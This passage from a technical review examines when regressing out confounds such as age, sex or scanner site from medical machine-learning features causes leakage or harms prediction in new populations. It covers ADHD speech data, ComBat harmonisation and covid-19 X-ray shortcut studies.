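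Leakage can also come from the shape of a feature's distribution. Suppose half of group A have values near 0 and half near 4, while everyone in group B has a value near 4. A value near 4 could then come from either group. Regressing out group membership subtracts each group's average, which is 2 for A and 4 for B. Group A's values are now near −2 and 2 and group B's are near 0, so two thresholds separate the groups. Hamdan and colleagues simulated a similar pattern with a target that was related to the feature only through the confound. Regressing out the confound should have reduced a decision tree's R², but instead increased it from 0.29 to 0.42.

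Leakage accumulates across features. In a simulation with skewed features that differed between two groups, regressing out the confounder barely improved a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) when it had one feature. With 100 features, regressing it out raised the model's R² from −0.02 to 0.18.

To see how common the problem might be, Hamdan and colleagues tested an extreme case on ten public datasets by treating the target itself as the confound and regressing it out of the features. Linear models got worse, as they should. Decision trees improved on eight of the datasets, and random forests and small neural networks on seven. On a dataset for predicting whether bank customers would take out a savings product, a decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98, even though the adjusted features had a typical correlation of 0.99 with the originals.

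Because removing noise can also improve performance, Hamdan and colleagues needed a separate test for leakage. They shuffled each feature's values among the people, which destroys its relation to the target, and then repeated the regression and training. On the shuffled bank data, the AUROC was 0.48 without regression and 0.99 with it. The shuffled features contained no signal to uncover, so the information must have come from the regression.

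Nobody would regress out the target in practice, but the researchers saw possible leakage with artificial confounds whose correlation with the target ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. It appeared in five of the ten datasets, and there was more of it at higher correlations.

### Diagnosing ADHD from speech

Hamdan and colleagues also found leakage in a realistic clinical task, diagnosing attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech recordings. The dataset had 6,016 speech features for each of 126 people. Many people with ADHD are also depressed, and a useful test should detect ADHD rather than depression, so regressing out a depression score seems sensible. The score correlated with the diagnosis at 0.61.

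| Random forest trained on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original speech features | 0.71 |
| Features after regressing out age, sex, education and depression | 0.86 |
| Features after regressing out depression only | 0.91 |
| *Shuffled* features after regressing out depression only | 0.84 |

A developer who saw only the first two rows might conclude that deconfounding had produced a much better test. But the last row shows that a model can reach 0.84 with no information from anyone's speech. The 2022 preprint of *Confound-leakage* also reports 0.84 for a model trained on the part that the regression subtracts, which depends only on the depression score. The regression had apparently put about as much information into the shuffled features as the depression score contains. A clinic using the "deconfounded" model could diagnose ADHD in people who have depression but not ADHD.

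The researchers traced the leak to features that were not normally distributed. They ruled out limited precision because all the speech features were continuous. The model's ten most important features after regression were completely different from the ten before it. Fitting the regression only on healthy people didn't prevent the leak, as the AUROC on shuffled features still rose from 0.51 to 0.79.

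Later evidence of leakage in real data is limited. An October 2025 study, *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, used features of speech to predict results on two versions of a timed test of mental flexibility. Predictions improved after the researchers regressed out sex, age and education, and they attributed the improvement to leakage. The data had many features, and the confounds were strongly correlated with the target, both of which raise the risk of leakage. But the improvement was small and could also have come from removing noise, so the study is weaker evidence than the shuffled ADHD data.

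### Checking for leakage

Hamdan and colleagues recommend first measuring how strongly the confound is related to the target and to each feature, since a confound closely related to the target can leak the most information. The developer should then compare performance with and without regression and investigate any improvement. Running a linear model alongside the nonlinear one takes little extra work. Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage in linear models, though they do not rule it out, so an improvement that appears only in the nonlinear model is suspicious.

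The next check is to shuffle the features, regress out the confound, and train again. A score above chance is a strong warning of leakage, but a score at chance does not prove there is none. In the simulation where a tree's R² rose from 0.29 to 0.42, shuffling across all the people missed the leak because it also removed the difference in distribution between the groups that had caused the leak. Shuffling separately within each group preserved that difference and revealed the leak. Shuffling within groups is easy when there are two groups but difficult with a continuous confound or several confounds. Hamdan and colleagues know of no test that can rule leakage out.

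If leakage seems likely, a developer can switch to a linear model or handle the confound another way. One option is to discard people until the confound and the target are no longer correlated, but this introduces its own bias. Snoek and colleagues discarded 100 of their 217 people to balance brain size between men and women, and predictions of gender often improved, despite the smaller sample and the loss of a strong cue. The discarded people tended to be harder to classify. In a simulation chosen to make the effect clear, the model misclassified 75% of the discarded people and 20% of those kept. A score from the remaining people would therefore overstate how well the model performs on the whole population. A developer can also leave the features unchanged and test whether the model's predictions add anything to what the confound already predicts.

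## Whether removing age or sex improves prediction in a new population

Age or sex can play a different role in a new population in several ways, and only some of them imply that removing the variable from a predictive model will make it more accurate there. People usually argue for removal on the grounds that the model uses information about the variable, which is often true, and that the variable's role differs in the new population.

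### Whether models use age and sex

A model may carry information about age without using it to predict disease. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) tested whether models that diagnose disease from retinal photographs or chest X-rays use such information. In each model, a large pretrained network turns an image into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier predicts the disease from them. Sharma subtracted the average differences between older and younger patients and between men and women from these numbers, then retrained the classifier. The AUROC fell in all 12 combinations of network and disease. The largest loss was 0.09, for glaucoma in the PAPILA dataset, where the healthy people are younger than the patients.

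This loss has two possible explanations. The classifier may treat an old-looking retina as a sign of glaucoma because the glaucoma patients in the data are older. Or glaucoma and ageing may change the eye in similar ways, so that removing traces of ageing also removes traces of glaucoma. To test which explanation was right, Sharma paired each patient with a healthy person of similar age, so that age no longer predicted the diagnosis, and repeated the removal. The loss on PAPILA disappeared. In some tests on another glaucoma dataset and on X-rays of enlarged hearts, a small loss remained until Sharma also matched the pairs on sex. After that, no loss exceeded 0.005, which Sharma gives as the smallest loss the test could detect.

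The classifiers were therefore using age and sex as cues, which supports the first step of the argument. The evidence against the second explanation is weaker. To check the matched test, Sharma planted disease signal along the direction of ageing in one network's numbers. The loss across all patients grew from 0.022 to 0.081, but the loss in the matched test was only 0.004, below that test's threshold. The test was more sensitive on chest X-rays.

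Glaucoma is more common in older people, so using age may improve a model's predictions at another hospital too. Sharma calls any use of the sample's association between age and diagnosis a shortcut. Whether using age helps at the other hospital depends on the second step of the argument.

### A worked example

"Age plays a different role" could mean that the new population is older or younger, that the disease is more or less common at a given age, or that ageing affects the measurements differently. The first two need different responses, as a small example shows.

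Let y be the severity of a disease and z a person's age, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In the training data their correlation is 0.6. The model has one feature, such as the shrinkage of a brain region, which increases with both:

x = y + z + e,

where e is independent noise with a variance of 1.

The first model predicts y from x. The variance of x is 1 + 1 + 2(0.6) + 1 = 4.2, and its covariance with y is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so the slope is 1.6/4.2 = 0.381.

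The second model uses x with age regressed out. The slope of x on z is also 1.6, so the adjusted feature is

x − 1.6z = y − 0.6z + e.

Its variance is 1.64 and its covariance with y is 0.64, which gives a slope of 0.64/1.64 = 0.390.

Both models then go unchanged into new populations where only the correlation between age and severity differs. For a model with slope b,

R² = 2b × (covariance of feature and y) − b² × (variance of feature).

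| Correlation in the new population | Raw feature: variance, covariance | R² | Adjusted feature: variance, covariance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, as in training | 4.2, 1.6 | 0.61 | 1.64, 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 3.0, 1.0 | 0.33 | 2.36, 1.00 | 0.42 |
| −0.6 | 1.8, 0.4 | 0.04 | 3.08, 1.36 | 0.59 |

Removing age reduces R² by more than half if the correlation stays the same, but improves prediction if the correlation disappears or reverses. The two models predict equally well at a correlation of about 0.12, so the correlation has to weaken by more than about four-fifths before removing age improves prediction.

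Suppose the new population is one standard deviation older, but severity depends on age as before. Average severity rises by 0.6 and the average of x rises by 1.6. The first model's predictions therefore rise by 0.381 × 1.6 = 0.61, almost the right amount, and its R² stays at 0.61. The adjusted feature measures each person relative to others of the same age, so its average does not change, and the second model underestimates severity by 0.6 on average. Its R² falls to −0.11, which is worse than predicting the new population's average for everyone. A difference in average age is therefore not a reason to remove age.

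These results depend on the strong correlation in the training data. If that correlation were 0.2 instead of 0.6, age would mostly act as noise in x, and regressing it out would raise R² from 0.42 to 0.47 even with no shift. Including age as a second input would raise R² further, to 0.51, because the model could then both subtract the noise and use the information age carries about severity. In a linear model with enough data, removing age can improve prediction more than including it only if the association changes.

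The adjusted feature also still contains age, as the term −0.6z. In the training data, this term cancels the information about age that comes with y, so the feature and age are uncorrelated. In a population where age and severity are unrelated, the term is not cancelled, and the adjusted feature has a correlation of −0.39 with age. The R² of 0.59 in the last row is partly luck, because −0.6z happens to correlate positively with severity when the association reverses.

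### The cost of removal when nothing shifts

In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026), Lin and Booth derived a formula for the R² that a model loses within a single population. In their simplest case, the outcome depends on one feature,

y = β₀ + β₁x + ε,

and x is higher by an average of μ in one group, which makes up a share p of the population. If x has a variance of σₑ² within each group and ε has a variance of σ², the variance of y is

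β₁²p(1 − p)μ² + β₁²σₑ² + σ².

The first term comes from the difference between the groups. Regressing the group out of x removes that term from what the model can explain, so R² falls by

β₁²p(1 − p)μ² / Var(y).

For example, suppose two groups are the same size, and β₁ and both noise variances are 1. If the feature differs by 2 between the groups, the first term is 0.25 × 4 = 1, and removal lowers R² from 2/3 to 1/3. If it differs by 6, R² falls from 0.91 to 0.09. Removal lowers R² most when the feature differs most between groups, which is also when a developer is most likely to notice the difference and want to remove it.

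In this setup, the group affects the outcome only through the feature. Blood pressure is a rough real-world example, since it rises with age and increases the risk of stroke. Regressing age out of blood pressure discards part of a cause of stroke, leaving only how high someone's pressure is for their age. Lin and Booth do not consider new populations, but their equation for y is the same in both groups. If it also holds elsewhere, the original model will stay correct however the mix of groups changes, so removing the group signal cannot improve its predictions.

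### When only the mix of ages changes

Dockès and colleagues first studied a change in the mix of ages using a simulation with two features. Healthy and diseased people followed nearly parallel paths through the feature space as they aged, and the disease became more common further along. The target population was older than the training population. Without any correction, a flexible classifier still worked well in the target population, but a linear one did poorly. Regressing out age removed most of the separation between healthy and diseased people, and both classifiers did badly in both populations.

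Dockès and colleagues used real data from UK Biobank to predict who smokes. The 29 features included lung function, coffee and alcohol intake, and white blood cell count. They drew a young sample, with 90% of people from the youngest fifth of the dataset and 10% from the oldest fifth, and an old sample with these proportions reversed. They trained on 90,000 people and tested on 9,000, using every combination of young and old. Models did best when the training and test people came from the same sample, so the age shift did matter. But regressing out age lowered performance in every combination, both for a linear model and for gradient boosting, a flexible method that adds up many small decision trees.

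The features also included age at recruitment and year of birth. Regressing out age therefore removed all of the first and nearly all of the second, as well as adjusting the other features. The experiment does not show how much of the loss came from removing these two and how much from adjusting the rest.

The experiment also tested only a shift in the age mix. Old people in both samples came from the same part of UK Biobank, so they were equally likely to smoke. In the worked example, removal also makes prediction worse when only ages change. The experiment therefore supports keeping age when the age mix differs. Dockès and colleagues advise against removing confounding signal from predictive models in general, but their data do not cover a population where the link between age and smoking is different.

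### Importance weighting

Dockès and colleagues recommend considering importance weighting instead, which leaves the features alone and changes how much each training example counts. The weight is

w(x, y) = p_target(x, y) / p_training(x, y),

the ratio of how common such a person is in the target population to how common they are in the training data. Training then minimises Σ wᵢL(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) instead of the ordinary sum of losses. On average, the weighted training error of a given model equals its error in the target population, provided that every kind of person in the target population can also appear in the training data.

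In the smoking experiment, people from the oldest fifth made up 10% of the young sample and 90% of the old one. A developer training a model on the young sample for use on the old one could give each person from the oldest fifth a weight of 9 and everyone else a weight of 1/9.

Usually the two populations differ in more complicated ways. A developer can then train a second classifier to distinguish people in the target population from people in the training data, and weight each person in the training data in proportion to the classifier's estimated odds that they come from the target population. The classifier's probabilities need to be calibrated, and very high accuracy is a bad sign because it means the populations barely overlap. If only the distribution of the features differs, the developer needs no outcome data from the target population.

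Weighting improved the linear model when the ages shifted, because it moved a straight boundary that had been fitted mainly to the other age group. It made gradient boosting worse, because that model already fit the pattern in both age groups, which left little for weighting to improve.

Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, because a few heavily weighted people dominate the result. A standard approximation for this size is (Σw)²/Σw². With weights of 9 and 1/9, the 90,000 training examples would be equivalent to about 11,000 equally weighted ones.

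Gradient boosting beat the linear model in every configuration. With this much data, switching to a flexible model is a better response to an age shift than removal or weighting. A researcher with a few hundred brain scans may have too little data for this.

### When the association disappears

Removing age or sex should improve prediction when it is associated with the target in the training data but not in the new population. Rao and colleagues created this situation twice with real brain scans.

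In the first experiment, they predicted scores on a 30-point test of cognitive function, with sex as the confound. They selected 400 people from a large study of Alzheimer's disease so that sex was not significantly associated with the score, and split them into two halves. Each half supplied four biased training sets of 100 people, in which men tended to score higher than women. They tested each model on all 200 people in the other half. In the second experiment, they predicted the ages of 272 healthy people over 47, with the hospital that scanned them as the confound. In the biased training sets of 80 people, those from one hospital tended to be older. The test sets had 136 people and no association between age and hospital.

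Rao and colleagues compared four approaches, all using linear models. The baseline ignored the confound. The second regressed it out of the scans, and the third added it as an input. The fourth was instance weighting, a form of importance weighting. Because Rao and colleagues assume that the populations differ only in their mix of people, the weights depend only on the confound c and the target y. If these are independent in the target population and each is distributed as in the training data, the weight is

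w = P(y) / P(y | c).

For example, suppose half of the people in a training set have high scores, including 75% of the men and 25% of the women. Each high-scoring man gets a weight of 0.5/0.75 = 0.67, and each high-scoring woman gets a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2. With 100 people of each sex, there are 75 high-scoring men and 25 high-scoring women, and after weighting each group counts as 50 people. Estimating such weights is much easier than comparing the distributions of whole scans, which had more than 150,000 features.

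The table gives the average squared error on the unbiased test sets. The gap is the average difference in squared error between the sexes or hospitals, measured separately among people with low and high values of the target.

| | Cognitive score: error | Gap between sexes | Age: error | Gap between hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the confound | 8.02 | 4.79 | 30.08 | 5.47 |
| Regressing it out | 7.94 | 6.20 | 31.66 | 15.97 |
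| Adding it as an input | 8.43 | 4.84 | 31.54 | 8.86 |
| Instance weighting | 8.02 | 4.56 | 29.91 | 5.28 |

No method was clearly more accurate than ignoring the confound. Regressing out sex gave a slightly lower error when predicting cognitive scores, but when Rao and colleagues weighted men and women equally, its error was slightly higher than the baseline's (8.20 against 8.05). Regressing out the hospital gave the highest error of any method when predicting age. Every approach predicted better after training on unbiased samples, so the bias did reduce accuracy, but none of the corrections fixed this.

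Regression also changed which groups received the better predictions. With the baseline, training on biased samples shifted accuracy in favour of low-scoring women and high-scoring men, who were over-represented in training. Regressing out sex shifted it in favour of low-scoring men and high-scoring women. The same reversal occurred with hospitals. Rao and colleagues interpret this as overcompensation.

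The worked example suggests how overcompensation arises. Men in the biased samples had higher scores, so regressing out sex also removed the part of the sex difference in scans that reflected those scores. In the example, the raw feature contains +z, so using it overpredicts severity for people with a high z. The adjusted feature contains −0.6z, so using it underpredicts severity for them. Rao and colleagues fitted the regression to the training and test scans together. Because sex and score were unrelated in the test scans, fitting it to the training scans alone would probably have overcompensated more.

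Instance weighting made little difference, and its predictions were identical to the baseline's for 9 of the 16 training sets. Rao and colleagues suspect that weights have little influence when there are far more features than people. Another possible reason is that, although the weights make the training data representative, x still mixes severity with age and the model cannot separate them. In the worked example, weighting the training data until age and severity are uncorrelated changes the slope only from 0.381 to 0.333. In a population where they are uncorrelated, this raises R² from 0.327 to 0.333.

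Adding the confound as an input was worse than ignoring it in both experiments. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the form of the model, since a linear model is only an approximation. However, a model of the right form can also predict poorly in a new population. In the worked example, a linear model that uses both x and age has an R² of 0.61 in training, which falls to 0.34 when the correlation disappears, because the model has learned that older people tend to have more severe disease and this is no longer true. A model trained in the new population would reach 0.50.

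These experiments are too small to rule out a benefit from removal. The differences in error were often only a few per cent, and the training sets drawn from each half overlapped. The bias may also have been mild, because Rao and colleagues required only that the association be statistically significant, and with 100 people a correlation of about 0.2 is enough. They did not test an association that reverses, the case where the worked example shows the largest gain. A scan also has many features, so a linear model may offset the effect of sex on one brain region by using others, which leaves less for removal to improve.

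### When selection changes the association

The strongest argument for removal comes from *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* (Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues, 2020). It considers tasks where the disease causes the features, such as symptoms, and where the way patients reach a hospital creates an association between the disease and a confound. In its hypothetical example, white patients with severe disease are over-represented in data from a hospital in one city, and non-white patients with severe disease are over-represented in data from a hospital in another. Race has the same effect on risk and symptoms in both cities, but its association with severity in the data reverses, so a model trained at the first hospital could fail at the second.

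Chaibub Neto and colleagues object to methods that correct only the training data, such as matching and weighting. Even if a model is trained on perfectly balanced data, new patients' features still contain the effect of the confound, so the model's error depends on how the confound and the disease are associated in the new population.

Chaibub Neto's *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks* (2020) proposes regressing each feature on the confound and the target together, then subtracting only the confound's part from the features of both training and test patients. The regression needs the target only in the training data, so for a new patient the developer needs only the features and the confound. In the worked example, the regression coefficient for age (z) is 1 when severity (y) is held fixed. Subtracting z from x leaves y + e, which has no age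 term of its own.

| R² when the correlation is | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw feature | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Raw feature, balanced training data | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Age regressed out in the usual way | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Only the direct effect of age subtracted | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last method gives the same R² regardless of the correlation. Balancing the training data barely changes the results for the raw feature, as expected from Chaibub Neto and colleagues' objection.

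Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated training data with five features and a correlation of 0.8 between confound and target. They tested the models on nine populations in which the covariance between confound and target fell step by step from 0.8 to −0.8. The average error of their method stayed constant as long as the variance of the target did, while the errors of the alternatives changed. When the variance of the target also changed, their method became less stable, though it was still the most stable of those compared.

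They then tried to detect Parkinson's disease from smartphone movement sensors, with age as the confound. They trained on 2,933 examples and tested on 901 with the same association between age and diagnosis as the training data, and on 900 with the association reversed. Over 100 random splits, performance fell considerably less with their method than with matching, weighting, adjusting only the training features, or no adjustment.

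A reversed association is an extreme test, however, because Parkinson's disease becomes more common with age everywhere. In the worked example, the stable method also predicts worse than the raw feature as long as the correlation stays above about 0.37. The method makes sense if a developer expects a large change and does not know its direction.

The method also relies on several assumptions. The developer must know the confounds and have their values for every new patient. The effects of the confound and the disease on the features must be roughly linear and the same in both populations. The disease must also cause the features, so the method does not suit a model that predicts strokes from blood pressure, because blood pressure is a cause of stroke.

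A developer who knows how common the disease is at each age in the new population can correct the model's predictions instead of removing age, by applying the earlier correction for prevalence separately at each age. Suppose a calibrated model that uses age gives a 75-year-old a risk of 60%, or odds of 1.5. Half of the 75-year-olds in the training data had the disease, compared with 20% at the new clinic. The odds of disease at that age are therefore 1 to 1 in the training data and 1 to 4 at the clinic, so the correction divides the person's odds by four, giving 0.375, or a risk of 27%. This correction requires patients of the same age and disease status to have similar features in both places.

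Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest resampling the training data to match the new population's figures when these are known. In the worked example, resampling works well only if the model also has age as an input. At a correlation of −0.6, a model trained on matched data reaches an R² of 0.61 with age and 0.09 without it.

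## Removing the traces of scanners, hospitals and acquisition settings

The case for removal is strongest for acquisition variables, because their link to a disease usually comes from how researchers collected the data. However, common removal methods can also remove some of the disease signal.

Suppose a study scans 100 people on each of two machines, and 80 of those scanned on machine A are patients, compared with 20 on machine B. A model that recognises only the machine can classify 80% of these people correctly, but it has no basis for predicting who is a patient at a third hospital whose machine was not in the study.

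### Covid-19 radiographs

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported models that detected covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy, but their positive and negative images came from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained a network the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They used 408 positive images from an online collection compiled from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from one American hospital.

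The network did well on held-out images from these two sources but lost half its predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the first set also produced a large drop, even though the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region. Simpler models generalised no better. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of covid-19 in it, so different definitions of a case probably did not cause the drop.

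DeGrave and colleagues then mapped which pixels influenced the predictions. These were sometimes in the lungs, but often at the edges of the image or on the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Swapping these letters between one positive and one negative image multiplied the predicted odds of covid-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. According to the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school, several hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty models, although it was unclear whether anyone used it for patient care.

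If every positive image in a dataset comes from one source and every negative image from another, no statistical correction can separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the source. Adversarial training, which trains a network to discard information about the source, also fails because it would discard the diagnosis too. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing training images in the same way as the target population's images will be.

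### What centring by site removes

When each site has both patients and healthy people, the simplest correction is to subtract each site's average from the values measured there. This is the same as regressing out the site. In the two-machine example, suppose disease raises a feature by 1 unit and machine A adds 3 units to everyone's value.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients / healthy people | 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 |
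| Average for patients / healthy people | 4 / 3 | 1 / 0 |
| Average for everyone | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| After centring, patients / healthy people | 0.2 / −0.8 | 0.8 / −0.2 |

Across both machines, patients now average 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 and healthy people average −0.32, so the gap between them has fallen from 1 to 0.64. Machine A's average was high partly because most of its people were ill, and centring removed that part along with the machine's own effect. The gap shrank by 0.36, the square of the 0.6 correlation between machine and diagnosis. With 95 patients on one machine and 5 on the other, the gap would fall to 0.19.

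Centring also makes a person's value depend on the share of people at the hospital who are ill. At a new hospital where 10% of people are ill, healthy people would average −0.1 after centring, compared with −0.32 in the training data, so a threshold chosen on the training data would flag more of them.

Subtracting the average of the *healthy* people at each site avoids both problems if every site has scanned enough of them. *Effect of data harmonization of multicentric dataset in ASD/TD classification* (2023) describes this approach for autism. Ordinary regression can be worse than not correcting for site at all. When Rao and colleagues regressed out the hospital, they predicted age less accurately.

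### ComBat

Harmonisation means adjusting measurements from different sites to make them comparable. The standard method for brain scans is ComBat, which researchers first developed for genetic data. For a single feature, Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025), in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*, write its model as

yᵢⱼ = α + xᵢⱼᵀβ + γᵢ + δᵢεᵢⱼ,

where yᵢⱼ is the value for person j at site i, α is the intercept, and xᵢⱼ holds covariates such as age and sex, whose effects are β. Site i adds γᵢ to everyone's value and multiplies the random variation εᵢⱼ by δᵢ. After estimating these quantities, ComBat removes the two site effects and keeps the rest:

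y*ᵢⱼ = (yᵢⱼ − α − xᵢⱼᵀβ − γᵢ)/δᵢ + α + xᵢⱼᵀβ.

Including age as a covariate lets ComBat remove the scanner effect from a site with older people without also removing the age effect. Estimates of γ and δ are noisy at small sites, so ComBat also pulls each feature's estimate towards the site's average over all features. For γ, the weight on the feature's own estimate is Jτ²/(Jτ² + δ²), where J is the number of people at the site and τ² is the variance of the site's offset across features. If δ² is 1 and τ² is 0.04, the weight is 0.5 with 25 people and 0.8 with 100.

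ComBat assumes that age and the other covariates have the same effect at every site. Jodoin and colleagues tested this assumption with scans of 441 healthy adults, some of which they altered to imitate a second scanner. ComBat corrected a constant offset almost perfectly. It failed when the feature changed with age at very different rates on the two scanners, which can happen if a scanner multiplies every measurement instead of adding to it.

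They also harmonised a site from a large Alzheimer's study to a reference group of healthy adults. The site had 100 healthy people and 52 people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. When they estimated the site effects from the healthy people alone, the patients remained outliers. When they estimated them from everyone at the site, ComBat moved the patients into the normal range, which is an example in real scans of the loss from centring.

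ComBat has no estimates of γ or δ for a site that was not in the training data, and *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025), a survey, lists poor generalisation to unseen data among its main limitations. Estimating them requires first scanning a group of people at the new site. In Jodoin and colleagues' tests, 16 to 32 people gave reasonable results, more than 64 brought little further improvement, and the group's ages had to span about 40 years.

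ComBat works on numbers extracted from scans, such as the volumes of brain regions. *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models* (2023) applied a variant to whole three-dimensional scans, which produced blurred images with artefacts. Neural networks can harmonise whole images, but images that look alike may still carry site effects. In *Evaluation of neuroCombat and deep learning harmonization for multi-site magnetic resonance neuroimaging* (2026), a network reduced visible differences in contrast between sites, but the same brain regions still differed significantly in volume. Running ComBat on the extracted volumes removed those differences.

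### Protecting the diagnosis, and leaking it

Developers can also "protect" the diagnosis by including it among the covariates. ComBat then compares patients with patients and healthy people with healthy people. In the two-machine example, it would estimate that machine A adds 3 units, subtract only that, and leave the full gap of 1.

However, ComBat's formula uses the covariates of everyone it harmonises, including new patients, whose diagnosis is exactly what the model is supposed to predict. Rearranging the formula gives

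y*ᵢⱼ = (yᵢⱼ − γᵢ)/δᵢ + (1 − 1/δᵢ)(α + xᵢⱼᵀβ).

Unless δ is 1, the diagnosis entered for a scan affects its harmonised value. For example, if δ is 1.25 and disease raises the feature by 1, the same scan gets a value 0.2 higher when labelled as a patient's than when labelled as a healthy person's. Across thousands of features, a model may be able to predict the diagnosis from such shifts.

In *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of leakage using a variant of ComBat. They built some datasets in which the site was closely linked to the target and others in which it was not. When the target was age, the linked data came from four sites whose age ranges did not overlap. When the target was dementia or mild cognitive impairment, one site had 100 patients and 10 healthy people, and the other had 10 patients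 and 100 healthy people.

| | Age error in years: linked / not linked | Dementia AUROC: linked / not linked |
|---|---|---|
| No harmonisation | 6.2 / 6.3 | 0.81 / 0.71 |
| ComBat, target not protected | 15.9 / 6.0 | 0.64 / 0.71 |
| ComBat, target protected with test labels | 4.3 / 6.2 | 0.84 / 0.71 |
| PrettYharmonize | 4.1 / 6.3 | 0.84 / 0.71 |

When site and age were linked in the data, ComBat without protection of the target removed nearly all the information about age, and the model predicted roughly the average age for everyone. Protecting the target prevented this but required labels that a clinic would not have. When site and target were not linked, harmonisation made little difference.

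Nieto and colleagues propose their own method, PrettYharmonize, which harmonises each new scan once for every possible label, makes a prediction from each version, and combines the predictions with a second model. It therefore needs no test labels, and they recommend it because it performs about as well as the methods that leak those labels.

The linked datasets are a poor test of that claim, because the people in the training and test sets came from the same sites. Ages within each of the four sites had standard deviations of only 1.6 to 6.1 years, so guessing each site's average age would have given an error of about 3.5 years, lower than any in the table. An improvement from 6.2 to 4.1 years could therefore mean that the model was relying more on the site. Better evidence comes from simulated data in which only the site predicted the target. On these data, PrettYharmonize scored 52% to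 59%, compared with 75% to 83% for a model without harmonisation and 50% for chance, so it removed most of the site signal but not all of it.

Harmonising the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets also causes leakage. *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* (January 2024) found, using simulations and scans of 1,740 healthy people from 36 sites, that this makes models look better than they are. In the simulations, the effect was worst when each site was small. Studies still evaluate harmonisation by predicting variables whose effects it was set to preserve. In *Spatially-informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction* (2026), a new variant of ComBat led to better predictions of age and Alzheimer's disease than the standard one, but age and disease status were both covariates in the harmonisation, so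 some of the improvement may have come from the labels.

### Testing on unseen sites

Leave-one-site-out testing, which holds out each site in turn, exposes models that depend on recognising the training sites. *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* (Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest comparison of results with and without harmonisation. It used brain measurements from 5,365 people, 2,288 of them with depression, in 30 cohorts. The researchers split the data into folds in two ways. One mixed all the cohorts in every fold, and the other kept each cohort whole, so that models were tested only on cohorts they had not seen. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the model that did best in the mixed folds. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of patients and of healthy people whom the model classifies correctly,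 so 0.5 is chance.

| | Cohorts mixed | Whole cohorts held out |
|---|---|---|
| No harmonisation | 0.639 | 0.513 |
| ComBat | 0.525 | 0.515 |

ComBat removed extra accuracy that the models had only in the training cohorts and did not improve predictions in new ones, although Belov and colleagues had expected it to help. The extra accuracy came largely from recognising the cohort, which helped to predict who was a patient because the share of patients ranged from 23% in some cohorts to 100% in four. When the researchers equalised the numbers of patients and healthy people within each cohort, accuracy in the mixed folds fell from 61% to 53%.

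A 2022 study of schizophrenia, *Graph Convolutional Networks Reveal Network-Level Functional Dysconnectivity in Schizophrenia*, had the opposite result. With whole sites held out, ComBat raised balanced accuracy from 61.0% to 79.1% for a neural network and from 62.3% to 73.4% for a simpler model. These gains are evidence of better generalisation only if the harmonisation did not use the held-out site's diagnoses.

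The two results can both be right, because harmonisation can only uncover a signal that is there. For schizophrenia, models trained and tested within a single site reached 66% to 79%, and 86% of the measurements differed significantly between sites among healthy people, so site effects may have been hiding a real difference. For depression, models for the larger single cohorts reached only 50% to 55%, so there was little signal for site effects to hide.

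An average over held-out sites can also hide large differences between them. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health*, from 2026, held out each of 17 sites after harmonising the training data. Its best model's accuracy was 0.63 at one site and 0.88 at another. A hospital considering the model cannot tell from the average what accuracy to expect.

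If developers harmonise the held-out site using its own scans, they test a procedure that needs a batch of scans from each new hospital. The score does not measure how well the model would work for the first patient scanned at a new hospital, before it has collected that batch.

Leave-one-site-out testing also cannot detect a shortcut that works at every site in the study. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken at both the original hospitals and new ones. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both of their datasets. Some of the networks' performance in external tests may therefore have come from these cues, so DeGrave and colleagues want developers to examine what a model uses as well as how well it scores.

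### Acquisition settings and race in chest X-rays

Acquisition settings can also differ by patients' race. Hospitals take frontal chest X-rays either from back to front, usually with the patient standing, or from front to back, often with a portable machine for patients too ill to stand. In one dataset described in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), 76% of White patients' images were front-to-back, compared with 69% of Black patients' and 66% of Hispanic patients'.

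In 2024 William Lotter studied how acquisition settings affect models that recognise race and models that diagnose disease. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites his work for the finding that the view is a major contributor to race recognition. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports that he also narrowed a gap between racial groups in how often a model calls sick people healthy (underdiagnosis) by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view.

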